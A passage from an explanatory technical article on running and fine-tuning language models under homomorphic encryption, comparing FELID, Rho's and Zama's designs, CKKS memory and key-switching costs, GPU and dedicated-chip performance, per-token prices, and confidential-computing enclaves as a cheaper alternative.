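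With 16 texts of 128 tokens, a column has 2,048 numbers, so 16 of the 768 columns fit in one ciphertext. The server still needs rotations to add columns that share a ciphertext, but computing the queries, keys and values of one layer takes 480 rotations, compared with 102,480 in the earlier design.

FELID also computes some nonlinear functions during bootstrapping. CKKS bootstrapping already evaluates a sine of the encrypted value, and another polynomial can turn that sine directly into the desired function's output. This reduced one activation step from 17.4 seconds to 4.0. Together with shallower matrix calculations, it reduced bootstrapping operations per batch from 2,300 to 919.

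#### What the 650 seconds cover

According to its abstract, FELID "completes fine-tuning" of a two-layer model with a batch of 16 in 650 seconds, but this is the time for only one training step. On an H200 GPU, the forward pass took 372 seconds, the backward pass 258 and the optimiser 20. The paraphrase-detection dataset has about 3,700 examples, so the usual five passes through it would take almost nine days.

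Zhang and colleagues measured the eightfold speedup against their own rewrite of the earlier method, which used their encryption library and took 5,238 seconds on the same GPU. This compares the algorithms fairly, but the published timings of Rho and colleagues imply that their original software would process 16 texts in about 820 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a much cheaper card. The library Rho and colleagues used bootstraps several times faster than FELID's, so in practice FELID is only slightly ahead. It could gain much more if it ran on the faster library.

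Larger batches reduce the time per text only slightly, from 45 seconds with 4 texts to 37 with 64, because bootstrapping takes most of the time and grows in proportion to the batch size. Zhang and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of layers as well, so a 12-layer BERT would need about an hour per step.

### Who ends up with the tuned model

| | Frery and colleagues | Rho and colleagues | FELID |
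|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | BERT-style, two layers | BERT-style, two layers |
| Text per step | 16 tokens | 16 texts of 128 tokens | 16 texts of 128 tokens |
| Time per step | 58 minutes | about 14 minutes, from the time per text | 11 minutes |
| GPU | one RTX 4060 (laptop) | one RTX 4090 | one H200 |
| Client during training | online, computing every nonlinear step | offline | offline |
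| Tuned weights | readable, with the client | encrypted, on the server | encrypted, on the server |

Zama's protocol handles a much larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, whose layers have roughly 70 times as many weights as those of the two-layer models. Llama can also generate text, while BERT-style models only analyse it. FELID processes far more text per step, but it runs on one of the most powerful GPUs available, so the table does not show which design is more efficient.

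Zama's client ends up with adapters that it can read, copy and use on any machine that has the public base model. It could probably have trained them on its own hardware, since a laptop GPU like the one in the test can fine-tune a model of this size far faster without encryption. The protocol would be more useful for models too large for the client's hardware, but the traffic and the server's computation both grow with the model.

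The protocol cannot hide the base model from the client, who sees both x and Wx and could solve for W after enough steps. A provider that wants to keep its model secret would have to use a design like FELID or that of Rho and colleagues, where the client sees only the final answers.

In these designs, neither side can use the tuned adapters alone. The server stores them but cannot read them, and the client has the key but not the base model. Every later query therefore has to run under encryption, which takes 26.5 seconds for a single text even with a two-layer model. The client also depends on the provider to keep the encrypted adapters intact, and it loses the tuned model if the provider shuts down, even if it has saved a copy of the adapters.

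## Where the time, memory and money go

Much of the slowness of encrypted inference comes from the size of the data. A number that takes two bytes in an ordinary neural network can take hundreds in a ciphertext, and the server has to read, multiply and move them all. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs encrypted language models on one or more GPUs. The CKKS parameters of its bootstrapping test show why ciphertexts are so large.

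### From 16 GB of weights to 112 TB

The test uses a ring of degree 65,536, so each polynomial has that many coefficients. The modulus is the product of 47 primes and is about 1,400 bits long. No processor can multiply numbers of that length in one step, so the server stores each coefficient as its remainders after division by each of the 47 primes. With the primes 5 and 7, for example, 4 becomes (4, 4) and 8 becomes (3, 1). Multiplying the pairs position by position gives (12, 4), which reduces to (2, 4), the remainders of 32. The primes in the test have about 30 bits each, so a remainder fits in a 32-bit word, or four bytes.

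You and colleagues do not list the resulting sizes, but they follow from the parameters by multiplication:

| Object | Polynomials × primes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One polynomial modulo one prime | 1 × 1 | 0.26 MB |
| 32,768 encoded weights | 1 × 47 | 12.3 MB |
| Fresh ciphertext | 2 × 47 | 24.6 MB |
| Key for one rotation distance | 8 × 59 | 124 MB |

A fresh ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and is about 375 times as large as the 64 KB they would fill as 16-bit values. It shrinks as it uses up levels, because rescaling removes primes, and is 0.5 MB once a single prime is left.

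The server could work with only 15 rotation keys, one for each power of two below 32,768. These would take up less than 2 GB, but rotating by seven places would need three rotations, by four, two and one. Designers usually store more keys to save time. According to *Cerium*, the evaluation keys for neural networks typically total 10 to 50 GB.

Weights take up more memory even when they stay unencrypted, because the server has to encode them as polynomials. Every 32,768 weights take up 12.3 MB once encoded, so the eight billion weights of Llama 3 8B would need about 3 TB, compared with 16 GB in the usual format. This estimate assumes that the server encodes each weight once, with all 47 primes. Encoding weights for ciphertexts with fewer levels left would take less memory, but many layouts need far more because they repeat each weight.

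One layer of Llama 3 8B has 218 million weights, which would fit into 6,656 polynomials. The THOR-style layout that Fan and colleagues tested needed 425,984, or 64 times as many. Every token uses the same weights, but the layout puts tokens in different slots and ciphertexts, and an encoded weight works only in the position the server encoded it for. *Cerium* reports that Llama 3 8B needs 112 TB of memory in total.

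One way to avoid storing all this is to compress the encoded weights, as the Cerium software does. This works because repeated numbers produce simpler polynomials. In the earlier example with two slots and Δ = 64, putting a 3 in both slots gives the polynomial 192, a single number instead of four coefficients. Cerium's compression cuts memory use by a factor of more than 100 without losing any information. That still leaves about 1 TB, more than the combined memory of eight H100 GPUs, so Cerium also has to move data between the GPUs and the server's main memory.

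THEMIS instead encodes the weights during the computation. It reuses the encoded weights, so it needs only an eighth to a sixteenth as many encodings as a comparable layout without reuse. The whole model runs in 59 GiB of GPU memory.

Memory also limits newer schemes. GL, a recent one, can multiply encrypted matrices directly, which CKKS cannot. But its ciphertexts and keys are so large that a straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of GPU memory even for a small language model, according to Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026). Their software, Terrazzo, keeps the data more compact during the nonlinear steps so that it fits on an ordinary GPU.

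### The operations that take the time

Multiplying two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients term by term would take 4.3 billion multiplications for each prime. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) avoids most of them by evaluating each polynomial at a fixed set of points, so that the server can multiply the two values at each point.

In a ring of degree 2 modulo 17, for example, X² counts as −1, and the two points are 4 and 13 because both square to −1. At these points, 1 + 2X has the values 9 and 10, and 3 + X has the values 7 and 16. Multiplying them point by point gives 12 and 7. Multiplying the polynomials directly gives 3 + 7X + 2X², which equals 1 + 7X because X² is −1, and its values at the two points are also 12 and 7.

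At degree 65,536, one transform takes about half a million multiplications. Transforming two polynomials, multiplying their values and transforming the product back takes 1.6 million multiplications. Servers normally leave ciphertexts in transformed form, so they can add them or multiply them by encoded weights without new transforms.

#### Key switching

Key switching, which follows every rotation and every product of two ciphertexts, takes much more work. The server multiplies part of the ciphertext by an evaluation key that contains noise. Suppose the ciphertext part is 2,749 and the noise in the key is 3. Multiplying them would produce noise of 8,247. If the server splits 2,749 into the digits 27 and 49 and uses a separate key part for each, the noise is only 27 × 3 + 49 × 3 = 228. When the key also contains an extra factor of 100, the server can divide the result by 100, which reduces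 the noise to about 2.

CKKS does the same with groups of primes as digits. In the bootstrapping test of You and colleagues, there are four digits, and the extra factor is the product of 12 more primes:

1. The server divides the 47 primes into four groups of at most 12.
2. It computes the remainders of each digit for all 59 primes. This step, called basis conversion, combines the remainders for several primes.
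3. It multiplies each digit by its part of the key and adds up the results. Each part is a pair of polynomials, which is why a key contains eight.
4. It divides by the product of the 12 extra primes, which leaves remainders for the original 47.

Basis conversion works on coefficients, while multiplication works on transformed values, so the server has to keep converting the data between the two forms. For a ciphertext with all its levels, a standard implementation needs about 350 of these transforms. This helps explain why Ran and colleagues found a rotation to be about 30 times slower than multiplying by an unencrypted number.

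Bootstrapping combines many rotations and ciphertext products, and took 18.8 milliseconds on an H100 in a test by You and colleagues. One operation can refresh 32,768 numbers, which works out to less than a millionth of a second each. Bootstrapping's share of the total time depends on the model. It dominated the running time of encrypted ResNet-20, but in THEMIS it took only about a fifth of the time for a layer of Llama 3 8B, which has much larger weight matrices.

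#### Waiting for memory

GPUs can often multiply numbers faster than their memory can deliver them. Reading a 124 MB rotation key takes an H100 at least 37 microseconds. A key switch multiplies each of the key's 31 million numbers only once. Even if each multiplication required ten basic operations, the arithmetic would take only about 9 microseconds.

Measurements by You et al. show the effect of memory bandwidth. An RTX 5090, a consumer card, can do three times as many integer operations per second as an H100 but has about half the memory bandwidth. It ran BERT-Base in 17.8 seconds, while the H100 took 15.0. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the steps that read large keys and encoded weights, which ran 1.43 times faster on the H100.

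Arithmetic speed still matters in other workloads. An RTX PRO 6000, which also has far more integer speed but less memory bandwidth than the H100, ran Llama 3 8B faster. One likely reason is that the method used for Llama turns much of the work into ordinary matrix multiplication, in which the GPU uses each number many times after reading it from memory.

### Better software and more GPUs

TurboFHE ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds on a single A100, while THOR reported 602 seconds on the same type of GPU. TurboFHE uses THOR's packing, polynomials and encryption parameters, so the improvement comes from the software that runs the operations. When You et al. moved THOR to Cerium's software, a layer took 5.16 seconds, or about 62 seconds for all 12. That move accounts for a factor of almost ten in the speedup, and TurboFHE's own improvements account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

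Much of this gain comes from giving the GPU larger pieces of work. A basic HE step occupies a GPU for only 5 to 10 microseconds, so starting each one separately wastes a lot of time. The GPU also has to write every intermediate result to memory and read it back. Cerium's compiler merges many steps into one program, which keeps intermediate results on the chip. TurboFHE also runs the first two steps of key switching once per ciphertext instead of once per rotation, since they are the same for all rotations of that ciphertext.

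Adding GPUs helps less:

| Task | One H100 | Two | Four | Eight | Speedup with eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bootstrapping | 18.8 ms | 14.7 ms | 12.6 ms | 11.5 ms | 1.6 times |
| BERT-Base | 15.0 s | 9.4 s | 6.3 s | 4.9 s | 3.0 times |
| Llama 3 8B, prefill of 128 encrypted tokens | 94.5 s | 59.9 s | 35.9 s | 25.3 s | 3.7 times |

Splitting one bootstrapping operation across GPUs means giving each GPU some of the primes. Each GPU can do the transforms and multiplications for its own primes independently, but basis conversion needs remainders stored on other GPUs. The GPUs must therefore exchange data during every key switch, and the link between H100s is about seven times slower than each card's own memory. The steps of bootstrapping also depend on each other, so the GPUs cannot work on different steps at once.

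With eight H100s, communication that the GPUs could not overlap with computation took about a quarter of the bootstrapping time. Even without it, bootstrapping would take almost 9 milliseconds, so the GPUs must lose time in other ways. They probably duplicate some work, and each gets too little to keep it fully busy.

When the links between GPUs are slower, adding more GPUs can reduce speed. Under a fixed plan, four RTX 5090s ran one bootstrapping operation 1.54 times as fast as a single card, but eight ran it only 1.34 times as fast. TurboFHE measures the hardware first and picks a plan to suit it. On RTX 4090s, it uses only one of the eight cards for this task. When a model has several ciphertexts to refresh, giving each GPU a whole one works better. This is why Llama gains more from extra GPUs than a single bootstrapping operation does, although normalisation and softmax still contain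 long chains of operations that must run one after another.

The Llama times are far shorter than the 366 seconds that Fan and colleagues needed on one H100. They also come from complete encrypted runs, in which the final activations differed from the expected values by only 0.035% overall. TurboFHE takes its encrypted algorithm from Sylph, a method from a group that includes Jung Hee Cheon, one of the inventors of CKKS, and uses You and colleagues' reimplementation of it. Sylph's own hand-tuned software took 20 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000s, slightly less than TurboFHE's 21.6.

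Shortening the wait also takes more total GPU time. One H100 processes a prompt in 94.5 seconds. Eight H100s finish almost four times sooner, in 25.3 seconds, but use 202 GPU-seconds in total, more than twice as many as one GPU.

### Chips built for encrypted computing

An H100's on-chip cache holds 50 MB, less than half the size of one rotation key. A chip designed for HE could have enough memory to keep keys and ciphertexts next to its arithmetic circuits. Those circuits would only need to handle whole numbers modulo a prime.

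Many published speeds for such chips come from simulations. *Cerium* compares its measured GPU times with three of these designs. On small networks, Cerium's GPUs matched CraterLake. They came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and 4.4 of Cinnamon, which uses several chips. All of these designs would need advanced manufacturing and fast stacked memory, which would make them expensive to produce. A simulated lead of two to four times over GPUs that anyone can rent is a weak reason to spend that much, unless the chip would also be cheaper to run.

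DARPA's DPRIVE programme has funded the development of chips, including Intel's Heracles. GPUs have advanced quickly in the meantime, and a consumer graphics card has already beaten the programme's speed goal.

Some start-ups build accelerators on existing hardware. *How TFHE Became Practical* (Gardrat, Leroy and colleagues) describes Zama's accelerator, which runs on an AMD Alveo V80. The V80 is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits developers can reconfigure after manufacture, so Zama doesn't have to produce its own chip. However, the accelerator speeds up TFHE, and most encrypted neural networks use CKKS.

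Belfort plans to build a dedicated chip with European Union funding, according to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database. The chip does not exist yet, but De Poorter says the company's hardware should by 2029 make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house.

Faster chips would also do little to speed up key loading. The 45 GB of evaluation keys that Belfort needs for each secret key would take about 0.7 seconds to load into a GPU over the fastest standard connection in the machines that You and colleagues tested, which is longer than Bel-0 takes to generate a token. Chen (2025) points out that designers often assume all the data is already in the accelerator's fast memory. That assumption may not hold for a cloud service, where every user has different keys.

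### The price of an encrypted token

Bel-0 uses eight B200 GPUs to produce 1.7 tokens per second, so each token takes 4.7 GPU-seconds. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports 6,519 tokens per second on one B200 for Llama 3.3 70B running unencrypted, a model almost nine times as large. By this measure, an encrypted token takes about 31,000 times as much GPU time as an unencrypted one from the larger model.

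*99.5k tps on a B200*, a developer's demonstration, reports 99,500 tokens per second on a single card for the same eight-billion-weight model that Bel-0 runs, which would make the ratio almost half a million. But the developer aimed for the highest possible throughput, and the demonstration is much weaker evidence than a benchmark that also measures how fast each user gets an answer.

These ratios are larger than the gap of roughly four orders of magnitude in running time that Al Badawi and colleagues found, because the ratios are based on the whole machine's work and not just one user's wait. An ordinary server reads the model's weights once and uses them for many users' tokens. In the SemiAnalysis benchmark, each user received 38 tokens per second, only 22 times as many as a Bel-0 user, but the same GPU was serving many users at once, while Bel-0's eight GPUs served one.

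According to SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, the unencrypted model can cost as little as $0.07 per million tokens on a B200. This is the cost to a very large cloud company of owning and running the hardware, and it counts prompt tokens, which take less work than answer tokens. Together with the speed above, it implies about $1.64 per GPU-hour. At that rate, Bel-0's answers would cost about $2,100 per million tokens, or 21 cents for a 100-token answer. A company that rents its GPUs would pay more.

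Belfort expects to reduce the price by letting several users share a B200, which it estimates could yield 2,800 tokens per dollar. That is about $360 per million tokens, roughly 5,000 times the price of the larger unencrypted model. Sharing would be harder if each user had their own keys, because four 45 GB key sets would fill nearly all of a B200's memory and leave no room for the model. Employees of one company could share a key, but then any employee who obtained the others' ciphertexts could decrypt their prompts.

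Homomorphic encryption is easier to afford for small computations. A fraud check or a comparison of two embeddings may cost only a fraction of a cent even at thousands of times the normal cost, and a few cents is little to pay for a medical result that a hospital could not otherwise get. A service that generates long answers for millions of people could not absorb the same increase.

### Confidential computing

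Companies that want to hide prompts from a cloud provider can already buy a much cheaper form of protection called confidential computing. It runs the model in a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which encrypts the program's memory. The processor decrypts the data inside the enclave and does ordinary arithmetic on it, so it needs no polynomial approximations, bootstrapping or oversized ciphertexts.

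In September 2026 the AI company Cohere added this protection to Model Vault, which runs its models for business customers. The system combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the prompts. Cohere charges the same price for the protected and standard versions, which suggests that the protection adds little to its costs.

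The remaining slowdown comes mostly from traffic between the processor and the GPU. According to NVIDIA, encryption limits how quickly data can move between the two, and the processor also has to encrypt each instruction that starts work on the GPU. The second cause matters most when the work comes in many small pieces, so giving the GPU more work at a time reduces it. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, reports that the slowdown therefore depends on the software that runs the model. Programs that NVIDIA has adapted for confidential mode slow down less than others. Tinfoil expects future hardware that encrypts the link directly to solve the problem.

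#### Trusting the chip

The customer has to trust the chipmakers and needs to know that the server is running the promised software in protected mode. The hardware therefore produces an attestation, a signed report on its configuration and the programs it has loaded. Cohere says it provides one with every answer, though Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. Cohere also plans to publish the software so that outsiders can check that it does not store or leak prompts.

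An attacker who extracts the signing key from a chip can forge such a report. In 2025, academic researchers did this on fully updated Intel servers, using a device that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to the memory connection. Their attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server, which the cloud provider has. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a curious administrator or a stolen password, but less well against a provider willing to tamper with its own machines.

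In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), Erica Portnoy and Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, question whether protected hardware is good enough for private messages. Apps such as Signal promise that only the participants can read a conversation. Portnoy and Klosowski worry about AI features that send those messages to a company's server, even one with protected hardware, and are less worried about features that run entirely on the phone.

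HE would keep the messages unreadable even if an attacker controlled the whole server, as long as lattice problems remain hard. But it doesn't prove that the server ran the right model, which attestation is designed to do.

A provider could run HE inside protected hardware. If the attestation failed, the user could no longer be sure that the answer came from the right model, but the prompt would still be encrypted. The hardware would add little to the price of HE, but it wouldn't reduce it either. Most companies have to choose between trusting a chipmaker and paying thousands of times more per token, and few have secrets that justify the higher price.
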